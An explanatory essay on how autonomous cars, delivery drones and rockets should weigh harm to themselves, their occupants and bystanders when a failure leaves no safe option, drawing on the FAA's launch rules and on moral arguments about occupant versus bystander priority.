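# How autonomous vehicles should rank harm to themselves, their occupants and bystanders when failure is unavoidable

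## What unavoidable failure is and whom it can hurt

An autonomous vehicle is a car or aircraft that software operates with no human at the controls. It can break while it is moving, and some faults leave no course of action that is safe for everyone. Every remaining option then endangers the vehicle, the people inside it, or people outside who had nothing to do with the trip. A priority ordering is an explicit ranking of these harms from worst to least bad, and the vehicle should avoid the worst first.

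Two cases illustrate most of the problem. In the first, a delivery drone loses a motor over a town and can no longer hold its height. Within a minute it will come down on a street, a back garden or a school car park. In the second, a driverless car with two passengers is travelling at motorway speed when its forward sensors fail. Its last good image of the road ahead is a second old. It can brake in its lane, with a lorry close behind, or steer for a hard shoulder it can no longer detect reliably.

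Something close to the first case happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. Gil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that an Amazon drone weighing about 83 pounds (38 kg) struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing after delivering shampoo to a customer's back garden. According to the customer, the cable knocked off a propeller. The drone came down on the neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was injured, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is investigating. Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare, but it also reports nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, and at that rate even rare faults recur. Gil lists three other incidents since October 2025: two drones hit a crane in Arizona, another hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and one crashed into a Texas apartment building.

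### The parties

A vehicle's occupants are the people it carries, whether or not any of them could take the controls. A bystander is a person outside the vehicle who did not choose the trip and whom the vehicle's failure endangers. The usual terms in regulations are "third party" and "other road user". Bystanders include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, such as the lorry driver behind the blinded car. The vehicle itself counts as a party only in the loose sense that a crash can destroy it and somebody has to pay for the loss. Other people's property, such as a neighbour's garage, needs a separate category because it is neither a person nor the operator's to sacrifice.

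Some cases don't fit these categories neatly. The Huntington Woods customer's wife had ordered shampoo, and the couple expected a truck until they learned, seven minutes ahead, that a drone would bring it. They benefited from the flight but hardly chose it. Animals are harder to place. In May 2026 experts working on the United Nations' rules for driverless vehicles reviewed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals among "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some of them asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

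Who is at risk depends heavily on the kind of vehicle. A delivery drone has nobody aboard, so its software can protect the people below by sacrificing only the drone and a parcel weighing at most five pounds. The main difficulty is locating those people. When an air taxi, a small electric aircraft that carries passengers, fails, its occupants are also at risk. Landing in a river would spare people on the street but might drown the passengers. An air taxi also cannot pull over and wait after a failure, because it has to come down somewhere.

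Luuk van Dijk, founder of the Swiss flight-control company Daedalean, told the magazine Flying that the need to choose whom to kill "arises more naturally in a driving situation than in the air", because engineers can train an aircraft to avoid anything it can detect. His company develops such avoidance systems, and his remark fits an aircraft under full control better than one that is already coming down.

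A robotaxi can usually stop within seconds, and belts, airbags and a steel body protect its passengers. But it drives within a metre or two of people without that protection, so the interests of occupants and bystanders conflict more often than they do in flight. A road vehicle can also be empty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h, distinguishes systems that allow occupants from those that may run only when no person or animal is inside. If a car of the second kind fails, it poses much the same problem as the drone, but at ground level.

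### Harm, risk and expected harm

Harm is what actually happens, such as a broken leg, a death or a hole in a roof. Risk is the chance of harm, and it can be high even when no harm follows. The Huntington Woods drone injured nobody, but that is weak evidence about how much danger it created on the way down.

A driverless car can also shift risk from one person to another without anybody noticing. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the transport researcher Noah Goodall discusses a patent for a driverless car travelling in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car. To maximise overall safety, it moves slightly towards the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. The effect would not be noticeable on any single trip, but over millions of miles Goodall expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small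 cars, who never agreed to take on the added risk.

To compare options, engineers need a quantity that combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. (Goodall, following formal risk analysis, calls this product the "risk"; the longer name avoids confusion with bare probability.) He takes an example from a Google patent, in which a driverless car waits behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light and could move into the left lane to see better. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, and being struck from behind a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%:

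- hitting a pedestrian: 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1
- being struck from behind: 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3

Goodall points out that the numbers are only illustrations. Still, the outcome that is ten times less severe carries three times the expected harm, so ranking harms by severity is not enough to decide what a vehicle should do. Hitting the pedestrian also hurts a bystander, while a blow from behind hurts the car's own occupants and whoever is in the other vehicle.

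An instruction to "minimise risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) tested this with a motion planner, the software that picks a car's path and speed, which could minimise either the risk the car faces or the risk other road users face. The two generally differed, so a path that is safe for the car may not be safe for the people around it.

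### Faults that leave a choice and faults that leave none

A ranking of harms is useful only while the vehicle can still do more than one thing. The standard definition of a serious driving fault allows for this. FAME's *DDT performance-relevant system failure* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, describes a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing the dynamic driving task (DDT), meaning the real-time work of driving, "on a sustained basis". A car in that state may still be able to drive reliably for ten seconds, or slowly for a kilometre.

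The faults vary widely. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop itself. They sorted these into driving failures within the conditions the car was designed for, arrival at the limits of those conditions, and events the design did not take into account. Their list includes power failure, flash ice, a lost radio link and violent interference by the occupants. Some of these faults leave nearly everything working. For example, a car that loses its back-up power supply steers and brakes as before until the main supply also fails.

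Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, gave Flying magazine the example of an aircraft with limited controls that must land immediately. It can reach a car park next to a school full of children, a field full of animals or an empty road. Its software is programmed to save human life first, then animal life, then property, so it selects the road. The choice is easy because the aircraft can reach all three sites, the software has accurate information about what is on each, and one of them is empty. The magazine also raises the complication of a school bus suddenly appearing on the road.

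At the other extreme, a fault removes all control and the vehicle goes where momentum and gravity take it. The Huntington Woods customer said of the drone, "Like a sick bird, it tried to go up." The investigation will have to establish whether its software could still influence where it came down. If it couldn't, no ranking of harms would have made a difference by then. A ranking could have made a difference before the emergency, in choosing the route, the number of spare motors, or whether to deliver to a garden with a cable near the flight path, because those choices also affect who is put in danger.

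### Fallback, and when the ranking is set

Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer carry on as planned, because of a fault or because it has left the conditions it was designed for. BSI (2023), the British standards body, lists four triggers: mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving automation, departure from the design conditions, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. On the road, the goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the automated driving system must reach that state itself in the most automated vehicles, levels 4 and 5 on SAE International's scale. In the air, the nearest equivalent is a forced landing.

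The right fallback depends on the surroundings as much as on the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt on the spot. The blinded car on the motorway has a fault as bad as the shuttle's, on a road as fast as the highway. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes the usual reasoning that a car with degraded sensors does best to stop as soon as possible and wait. Goodall warns that a complete stop is often unsafe on high-speed roads. Both are right, so the car needs a rule about whose danger matters more.

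Designers and regulators set most of that rule in advance. A human driver swerves around a jaywalker on instinct, but an automated vehicle, Goodall writes, follows logic "sometimes programmed years before the crash". Regulators are now setting part of the framework. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the depositary notice from the United Nations (2026).

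These rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management and its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, than on pass-or-fail tests. The draft guidance that accompanies them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible endings, with the choice expected to depend on the situation and on what the system can still do. The rules therefore leave much of the ranking to the manufacturer.

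The other moment comes in the seconds after the fault, when software applies those rules to specific places and people that the designers did not know about. Some of this work can start before the fault. Van Dijk argues that machine pilots can keep a plan ready for a failure that has not happened yet, whereas a human crew would notice the trouble and then start on a checklist. Even with human supervision, only the engineers' earlier choices guide the response in those first seconds. Jonathan Lovegren of the air-taxi company Wisk told Flying that an operator on the ground will monitor each flight, but that the aircraft will make immediate decisions about failures on its own.

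### How this differs from the trolley problem

Public discussion of the subject usually begins with the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driverless version, which Goodall retells, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel. The car can stay in its lane and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

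Goodall objects that such stories assume perfect knowledge and offer only two options, each with a certain outcome, while a real car has many options and can only estimate probabilities. It might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run out and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The severity of a crash is also uncertain, since a 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Unlike the tram, a real car might also swerve part of the way, without touching the wall, and give the child a chance to get clear.

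Unlike the car in the tunnel story, which works perfectly, a failing vehicle may have a fault in the sensors, software or power supply it needs to determine which options remain. For example, an aircraft may be unable to reach the emptiest landing site because its software calculated its range as if a stopped motor were still running. This is a reason to prefer options that stay tolerable when the range estimate is wrong, such as a nearer field that is slightly less empty.

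The decision also differs from the tram problem in that it is normally about where to stop or land, and it endangers whoever happens to come round the bend in the next few minutes. That makes it feel less like a moral choice. Goodall argues that it is still one, because once software encodes an imbalance in risk, the imbalance leads to actual crashes across all the vehicles that run it.

He does not want to discard the thought experiments, which are useful as tests. For example, if a car programmed to maximise overall safety had to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wore a helmet, it would always hit the one with the helmet. Many people would find that unfair, and it is better to discover this before cars use the rule.

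The remaining questions are fairly concrete. Should the survival of the vehicle count for anything once people are in danger? Do occupants, who chose the trip, have a weaker claim to protection than bystanders, and do law and public opinion agree on the answer? A ranking might be strict, so that no amount of property damage outweighs danger to a person, or it might let software trade one harm against another at a fixed rate. Engineers then have to use the ranking to decide where a crippled aircraft should come down, where a failing car should stop, and which hazard should determine the vehicle's response when two call for opposite manoeuvres. Proving that a vehicle always follows its ranking would not show that the ranking is right.

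## Whether the vehicle's own survival should count

Suppose the delivery drone that has lost a motor over a town can still reach either a lake with nobody on it or a lawn in a park. In the lake, the drone and its parcel would be a total loss. On the lawn, the drone would probably land in one piece, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would hit one of the people sitting around the edge. Which landing is better depends partly on what the drone's survival is worth, and to whom.

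Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. On almost any view, a delivery drone has only instrumental value. If it vanished and nobody lost anything, nothing bad would have happened. So any reason to save it must come from what it does for somebody. The drone costs money, carries a payload and is part of its operator's business, and a vehicle under control hurts fewer people than one out of control.

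### Four reasons to save the vehicle

The drone's price is a stronger reason to count its survival than it first appears. If the drone costs 50,000 dollars (an invented figure), software that always chose the lake would destroy about a thousand drones, worth 50 million dollars, for each person it spared from being hit, and many of those people would have survived the blow. Societies turn down safety measures that cost less than that per person spared.

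But the owner chose to fly, can insure the drone and can reduce the losses by fitting a spare motor. Having to pay for every ditched drone also gives the owner a reason to buy better motors. The people on the lawn gain nothing from the flight, and money can't undo a fractured skull. For these reasons, the vehicle's price should count for much less than injury to a person. It could still matter in some cases, for instance if the chance of hitting someone on the lawn were one in a billion.

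The payload is not a separate reason to save the vehicle. Losing a parcel of shampoo adds a few dollars to the financial loss. Losing blood meant for someone in surgery may kill the patient, but that belongs with the other harms to people. A payload can also be a reason to avoid ditching in water. For example, a drone carrying pesticide should not come down in a reservoir.

The operator's commercial interest usually matches everyone else's, since an injured child is far worse publicity than a lost drone. The two conflict in the lawn case because ditching is a certain and visible loss, while 999 out of 1,000 landings on the lawn would look like successes. A company that judged its software by the number of drones recovered would tune it to favour the lawn, and might see good results for years. Outsiders have reason to check for this because the operator also writes or buys the software.

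Control is different because it protects the people in danger. A drone with some power left can pass over a busy street and reach the lake, and a car with working brakes can leave its lane. The software should therefore preserve the remaining motors, battery and sensors early in an emergency. This reason no longer applies once further control would protect nobody. A simple test is whether anyone would be in more danger if the vehicle stopped working at this moment. Someone would be if the drone were over the street, but not if it were a metre above the water. The value of control is therefore a reason to keep the motors running as far as the lake, but not a reason to choose the lawn, because an intact drone protects nobody once it has landed.

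When people are aboard, the vehicle's survival matters until it has stopped and they are out, because the cabin and belts protect them. An empty car parking itself could hit a concrete pillar to avoid a pedestrian and harm only its owner's property, but the same manoeuvre would endanger a family if they were inside.

### Asimov's third law

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", are an early ordering that includes the machine's own survival. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Because self-protection comes last, a drone that followed these laws would choose the lake, however expensive the drone was.

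As a guide for a failing vehicle, the list has large gaps. Property does not appear in it, so a robot that could save itself by crashing through a neighbour's garage would have to do so, unless somebody ordered otherwise. (Computer scientists in Liverpool later chose to rank an unmanned aircraft above property, while NASA's crash-management software for small drones ranks the aircraft below it.)

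The First Law also covers only harm, with no provision for degrees of risk. Landing on the lawn or in a crowded street might injure someone, so the law, read literally, rules out both, along with the original take-off. A vehicle that is coming down normally has to choose between options that all carry some danger, and the law provides no basis for that choice.

Ranking obedience above survival also causes trouble when an order endangers the machine. The machine must obey whoever gives the order and however poor the reason, so a bored teenager in the park could tell the drone to destroy itself in water. "Runaround" describes a subtler case. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need because their life support will soon fail. They give the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself, because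 the robot was expensive. When Speedy meets a danger near the selenium pool, it runs in circles at the distance where the order and the danger balance. One of the engineers has to risk his life in the heat before the First Law, which requires Speedy to protect humans, overrides both.

Asimov wrote the laws in strict order of priority, but the robot in the story in effect weighs them against each other, and someone had given self-preservation extra weight because the robot was expensive. This change nearly kills two people, although no one decided that the robot mattered more than they did.

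Decades later, Asimov restated his laws of robotics as rules for tools. A tool must stay intact during use unless it has to be destroyed to do its job or to keep people safe. Rocket engineers were already following much the same principle.

### Vehicles built to destroy themselves

A flight termination system ends the flight of a vehicle that has become dangerous. NASA's *Safety Considerations when Repurposing Commercially Available Flight Termination Systems* describes the usual kind on rockets, in which explosive charges rupture the propellant tanks and the engines shut down. The rocket then stops travelling towards a town, and less of its fuel reaches the ground in one piece. The FAA also recognises gentler systems that cut the thrust so the vehicle can land. Drones can also carry termination systems, and one patented design uses two separate sensors to estimate whether the aircraft would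 come down inside a protected area.

On many launches, an officer on the ground gave the command to terminate the flight. Software can now do this, and Marzolf (2025) describes autonomous termination systems as standard equipment on space launches.

1. Before the flight, engineers map the paths on which the rocket could still achieve at least one of its objectives. US rules call this a "useful mission".
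2. They calculate where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at different points, and set limits that keep the danger to people acceptable. Each limit includes a buffer for the delay between crossing it and the moment the thrust stops.
3. In flight, duplicate processors read satellite navigation and motion sensors. From these the software calculates the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped now.
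4. The software compares this point with the limits, and may also check spin rate, tank pressure and engine pressure. If the rocket breaks a rule, the software ends the flight.

Some limits are gates, which the rocket may cross only if its critical measurements are within the expected range. It typically reaches a gate before it passes over a populated coast. According to a presentation from UNOOSA (2019), the UN's space office, removing the human officer saves three to five seconds, which allows wider limits.

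The hardest case is lost data, because the cause could be a faulty sensor on a healthy rocket or a rocket that is tumbling. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide for launch companies, recommends that the software start a countdown when the data stops and abort the flight when it reaches zero. The length of the countdown depends on the rocket's state when the data stopped. If the rocket was already endangering a populated area, the guide advises waiting until a normally flying rocket would have passed that area.

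The rocket's price has no place in any of these comparisons. According to the FAA guide, every abort changes the objective from completing the mission to ending the flight with as little harm as possible. Until then, the mission's value does count. The guide uses the example of an Ariane 5 that lifted off in the wrong direction in January 2018 because of what it calls a programming error. A rocket like that may be working perfectly, and the guide would let it continue as long as the risk to the public on its new path stays within the normal limit. The mission's value can't justify exceeding that limit.

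NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that software for uncrewed rockets is designed to favour destruction when the termination system develops a fault, because failing to destroy a dangerous rocket would be the worse mistake. With a crew aboard, no single fault may destroy the vehicle, and the software may have to delay destruction so that the crew can escape. Engineers protect the rocket more carefully when it is keeping someone alive, as one would expect if its value is instrumental. The FAA guide excludes people on board from its casualty figures, so NASA has to add their protection separately.

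### The casualty limits behind the rule

Since March 2026, as the FAA (2026) announced, all US launch licensing has come under one set of rules, Part 450. A casualty in these rules is a death or a serious injury. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the limits for a single launch:

| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft and staff of neighbouring launch operations | 0.0001 expected casualties |
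| Staff of neighbouring launch operations, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one member of neighbouring staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance that dangerous debris hits |
| A critical asset, such as one that matters to national security | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its function |
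| A critical payload | 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its function |

If every launch posed the maximum risk allowed to the public, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. Some property has its own protection, but the table includes none for the rocket being launched.

These limits average over all launches, including those that go well. The rules therefore add a second measure, conditional expected casualties, which is the average number of casualties if a particular failure does happen. A failure that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and would cause 0.05 casualties on average adds 0.00005 to the expected casualties of the launch, half of what the public limit allows. But its conditional figure is 0.05, fifty times the threshold of 0.001. Above that threshold, the operator needs an abort system or exceptional proof of reliability, and above 0.01 the abort system has to meet a stricter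 standard. The conditional figure is the relevant one for a vehicle that has already failed, because the low probability of the failure no longer reduces the expected harm.

Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes proposals open for comment until 9 December 2026. One would let operators switch the abort system off for a single phase of flight and back on for a later one. Another would specify that conditional casualties for rockets that leave their path be calculated by averaging the flights that end in an abort with those that stray outside useful limits. A single average is easier to check, but a mild outcome could offset a bad one. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a broader licensing overhaul will follow in 2027.

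### What a parachute gives up

Unlike a destruct charge, a parachute may save the drone, but a drone under a simple round canopy cannot steer and drifts with the wind.

A drone of mass *m* that lands at speed *v* has an impact energy of ½*mv*². If it descends steadily from height *h* in a wind of speed *w*, it drifts a distance of *wh*/*v*. Halving the descent speed therefore cuts the impact energy to a quarter but doubles the drift.

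A 38 kg drone, the weight of the one that crashed in Huntington Woods, would hit the ground with about 22,400 joules if it fell 60 metres without a parachute, ignoring air resistance. With a parachute slowing it to 5 metres per second, it would land with 475 joules, nearly fifty times less. But the descent would take 12 seconds, and in that time a wind of 8 metres per second would carry the drone 96 metres, far enough to move it from the lake to the road beside it.

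The softer landing is also dangerous. According to the FAA guide, inert rocket debris has a 1% chance of causing a casualty when it hits with 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. The softer landing's 475 joules is about thirty times that, though the comparison is rough because a drone's broad body spreads the blow more than a metal fragment does.

Steering makes a failing drone less likely to hit someone, and a parachute makes a hit less severe. A drone that can still steer should usually head for the emptiest place within reach and open its parachute there, while it is high enough for the parachute to fill. A drone that can no longer steer loses nothing by opening the parachute at once. The owner's interest can distort this choice too, because opening the parachute early may give the best chance of recovering the drone but stops it from steering away from people below.

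### When the wreck does harm

The main objection to sacrificing a vehicle is that the wreckage can also hurt people. The FAA guide assumes that every abort sends some dangerous pieces to the ground. The problem is worse in the air, where the guide treats even a one-gram fragment as a hazard to aircraft, so breaking up a rocket to protect a town may endanger an airliner. That danger is growing with the number of launches. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the agency has dropped a rolling limit intended to reduce the danger. Near orbit, operators normally switch the abort system off, because an accidental abort there would leave debris in space.

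Sacrificing even a small vehicle can cause harm. A drone that dives into a dry field can rupture its lithium battery and start a fire. A sacrifice can also replace a small chance of serious harm with a certain minor harm that is worse in expectation. Suppose a drone can crash into a hedge, where flying twigs are certain to scratch a walker, or land intact on a path, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. If a scratch counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 10,000, the expected harm from wrecking the drone in the hedge is 1, ten times the 0.1 expected from landing on the path.

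The reply is that all of these are harms to people or to other people's property. They already belong in the comparison, and counting them gives the vehicle no value of its own. The drone should land on the path because of the walker, even if the drone is worthless. US launch rules take this approach. An abort must not raise the total risk to the public above the risk of continuing the flight, and the FAA tells operators in its guide to compare conditional expected casualties with and without an abort for each way the rocket might stray.

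That comparison depends on uncertain estimates of where people are and how the vehicle will break up. For this reason, when the guide judges whether an abort system is still worth keeping on, it disregards any reduction in conditional casualties of less than a factor of two. When two options are that close, neither is clearly safer, and it seems reasonable to choose between them based on the vehicle's price. However, the margin should be fixed before the flight, because an operator with an expensive vehicle has an incentive to judge the options close.

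## Occupants against bystanders in moral argument and public opinion

Once people are in danger, the price of the vehicle counts for little. That leaves the question of who should bear the danger when the vehicle is carrying somebody. Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger loses its brakes on a steep street. It can steer into a concrete barrier, with a 20% chance of killing the passenger, or roll on over a crossing, with a 60% chance of killing a woman who is walking across. (The figures are invented.)

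A car that puts its occupants first continues over the crossing. A car that puts bystanders first hits the barrier, as does one that counts everyone equally and minimises total expected harm, because 0.2 expected deaths are fewer than 0.6. If the barrier were a bridge parapet above a 40-metre drop, and the passenger had a 90% chance of dying, the car that counts everyone equally would continue over the crossing, while the car that puts bystanders first would still go through the parapet.

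### Occupants first

One argument for putting occupants before bystanders is that carriers owe a special duty to the people they carry. A ship's captain looks after his own passengers before those of another ship. Similarly, a robotaxi company takes a fare in return for safe carriage, and its passenger depends on it completely because she cannot control the car.

Special duties, such as a company's duty to the occupants of its car, mostly concern whom to help and rarely permit harming someone else. A bodyguard may pull his client out of a bullet's path, but he may not drag a passer-by into it. A defender of occupant priority can reply that a car that continues straight only fails to turn away from a pedestrian and doesn't use her as a shield. That reply would be stronger if nobody were responsible for the car's motion, but the company put the car on the street and is responsible for where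 it goes. It also owes a duty of care to the people on the street. The special duty to occupants does justify spending money on belts and airbags, and it might decide a case where the harms to occupants and bystanders are nearly equal.

Another argument for protecting occupants is that a car can be more certain of saving them. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine Car and Driver that the company's future driverless cars would protect the people inside. "Save the one in the car," he said (Morris, 2016, *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*). He argued that crashes are chaotic, so a car might sacrifice its occupant to spare pedestrians who could then come to harm anyway, and that it should therefore save those it knows it can save.

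Expected harm already accounts for uncertainty. If there were also a 10% chance that the robotaxi would bounce off the barrier and kill the pedestrian, the total for hitting the barrier would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 expected deaths, which is still half the total for rolling on. A car also has more information about its occupant than about anyone outside, including whether the occupant is wearing a seat belt. Often that information will indicate that the occupant would probably survive hitting the barrier, which is a reason to spare the pedestrian.

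Mercedes-Benz disowned the remarks within days. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, then the parent company, saying that Car and Driver had misquoted von Hugo. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems "are entitled to weigh the value of human ...", that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and that the company had never decided in favour of occupants. Car and Driver told Jalopnik that nobody had yet notified it of an error.

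The correction does not give a different ranking. Software that may not weigh lives still needs a rule for where to steer a car whose brakes have failed, such as staying in its lane. Daimler's answer was to avoid dilemmas through cautious driving. Von Hugo had made a similar point in the interview, saying that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. Prevention is a sensible priority for engineers, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when prevention fails.

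The remaining argument for favouring occupants is that people will refuse to ride in a car that might sacrifice them, and human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a ranking that favoured bystanders would prevent five more. If that ranking delayed the cars by one year, the five extra lives saved each year would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 lost. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that even if every driverless car protected its passengers, accidents would fall, because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text.

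The review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a study in which people were more willing to use cars with selfish software, which puts occupants first, and would pay extra for them. In a choice experiment, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, a lower accident probability made people much more willing to accept driverless cars, as did placing responsibility on manufacturers or software developers. A company could therefore win over cautious customers with a good safety record and clear liability.

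Even if the prediction about demand is right, it does not give occupants a stronger moral claim. It is a reason to tolerate a bias toward occupants because customers insist on it, and customers could insist on worse biases. A regulator might allow the bias for a few years, then stop allowing it once people were used to the cars.

### Bystanders first

The usual argument for putting bystanders before occupants starts from consent. A passenger who orders a robotaxi could have taken the bus, but a pedestrian on a crossing has no say in the trip. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) describe contract theories, a family of moral theories under which imposing a risk is justified only if the people it affects have agreed that it is acceptable.

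An objector can answer that the woman knows streets have cars on them and walks there anyway, and that the passenger did not agree to a brake failure when she accepted the ride. Both points weaken the contrast, but the passenger can still avoid the risk of riding by giving up one convenience, whereas the woman could avoid the risk from traffic only by staying indoors.

Benefit is a separate consideration from choice, because people can gain from risks they never chose. A passenger on the way to work benefits from the trip, while a bystander gets nothing from it. The bystander may still gain from driverless traffic in general, through safer streets or cheaper deliveries, and may be a passenger on other days. The gains and risks would even out if everyone rode and walked about equally often, but they don't for someone who only walks or cycles. Krügel and Uhl suggest a related reason for giving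 cyclists extra room, which is that cyclists impose less risk on other road users.

Pedestrians also have no vehicle around them to protect them, so a collision that bruises a passenger can kill them. Krügel and Uhl discuss a Google patent that would let a car keep more distance from vulnerable road users. But a rule that counts everyone's harm equally already favours the pedestrian, because her expected harm is greater. Adding extra weight for vulnerability counts the same fact twice. The extra weight makes more sense as a precaution when the software cannot estimate injuries well, as may happen after a sensor fault. It also doesn't apply to every bystander, because a lorry driver sits in a heavier vehicle than a robotaxi passenger does.

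The most distinctive argument is that the failing vehicle is itself the threat. Philosophers use the term "innocent threat" for someone who endangers others without doing wrong, or without acting at all. Robert Nozick gave the standard example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone throws a man down a well while you are at the bottom. He will survive because you break his fall, but the impact will kill you unless you destroy him first with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may fire, since he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka argued that you may not, because the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander would be.

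Jeff McMahan's example of a conscientious driver is closer to the robotaxi case. The driver maintains his car well and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may harm the driver to defend herself, because he chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others. The robotaxi passenger is between the driver and the man in the well, because she summoned the car but did not drive or maintain it.

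One version of the argument doesn't depend on how responsible the passenger is. If nobody had made the trip, the woman on the crossing would have been safe. Hitting her puts the danger of somebody else's journey on her, while hitting the barrier leaves it with the person whose journey it was. This seems to be the best reason for giving bystanders some priority. It applies when the car's own brakes fail, but not when the danger comes from outside. If a lorry rams the robotaxi and pushes it towards the crossing, for example, the passenger is as much a victim as the pedestrian.

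### Counting everyone equally

The argument for counting everyone equally needs fewer premises: a death is equally bad inside or outside the car, and a smaller chance of death is better than a larger one. The conclusion is that software should choose the option with the lowest total expected harm. Its defenders often ask people to imagine choosing a rule without knowing whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. If they had an equal chance of being anyone involved, the rule that minimised total deaths would give each of them the best chance of surviving.

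Real people do know something about whether they will be occupants or bystanders. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten US adults had never ridden in one as of February 2026. For now, most Americans face the risks of these cars only from outside them. A defender can reply that morality requires people to set such facts about themselves aside. But the consent and benefit arguments are objections to this uneven exposure, so setting it aside assumes that those arguments are wrong.

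Krügel and Uhl raise another difficulty, which is how to compare risks of death. Anyone who wants fewer deaths prefers one certain death to two, but it is less clear how to choose between a one-in-two chance that one person dies and a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but the second is more likely to end with nobody dead. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid any death could choose the second without valuing anybody's life less. Minimising expected harm is therefore one way of treating people equally under risk, and it needs its own defence. The usual defence is that it leads to the fewest deaths over very many failures.

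Equal counting also depends on good estimates, which usually come from the company that sells rides to the occupants. If the software slightly underestimates how badly pedestrians get hurt, it will favor occupants without anyone having declared that preference. One reply is that outsiders should check the figures. The other two rankings also need estimates, since the car still has to judge who is in danger.

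### Four hard cases

If the robotaxi's passenger is a six-year-old, the consent argument gives no reason to put her after the woman on the crossing, because she did not choose the trip. Her parents agreed to let her travel, but that does not mean they agreed that the car should sacrifice her for a stranger. The innocent-threat argument also weakens, because she is as passive as the man in the well. The remaining reason to put her second is that the danger comes from the vehicle carrying her. The case for putting occupants first seems stronger here because a carrier has an unusually strong duty to a child, but it loses this advantage if there is also a child on the crossing.

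If the car carries an adult and the man on the crossing has ignored a red light while looking at his phone, he chose some of the risk he faces, which weakens the case for protecting him first. But he accepted the risk from cars with working brakes, which might have stopped for him. Carelessness is also a poor reason for someone to die, and software with only a second to act can't reliably distinguish a reckless man from a confused or deaf one. Counting everyone equally ignores blame, which seems close to right for a machine that would be bad at assigning it, although blame could reasonably settle a tie.

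Both strict rankings are hard to defend when the groups differ greatly in size. An occupants-first car carrying one person would kill ten people on a crossing to save its occupant. A bystanders-first minibus with eight passengers would go through a parapet and kill all eight to spare one pedestrian. Supporters of either ranking can instead give the group they favor extra weight, for example by counting each bystander as two occupants. If deaths were certain either way, the minibus would then hit the pedestrian, because eight outweighs two. This position is plausible, but it replaces strict priority with a count of lives in which one group counts for more, and its supporters have to justify how much more.

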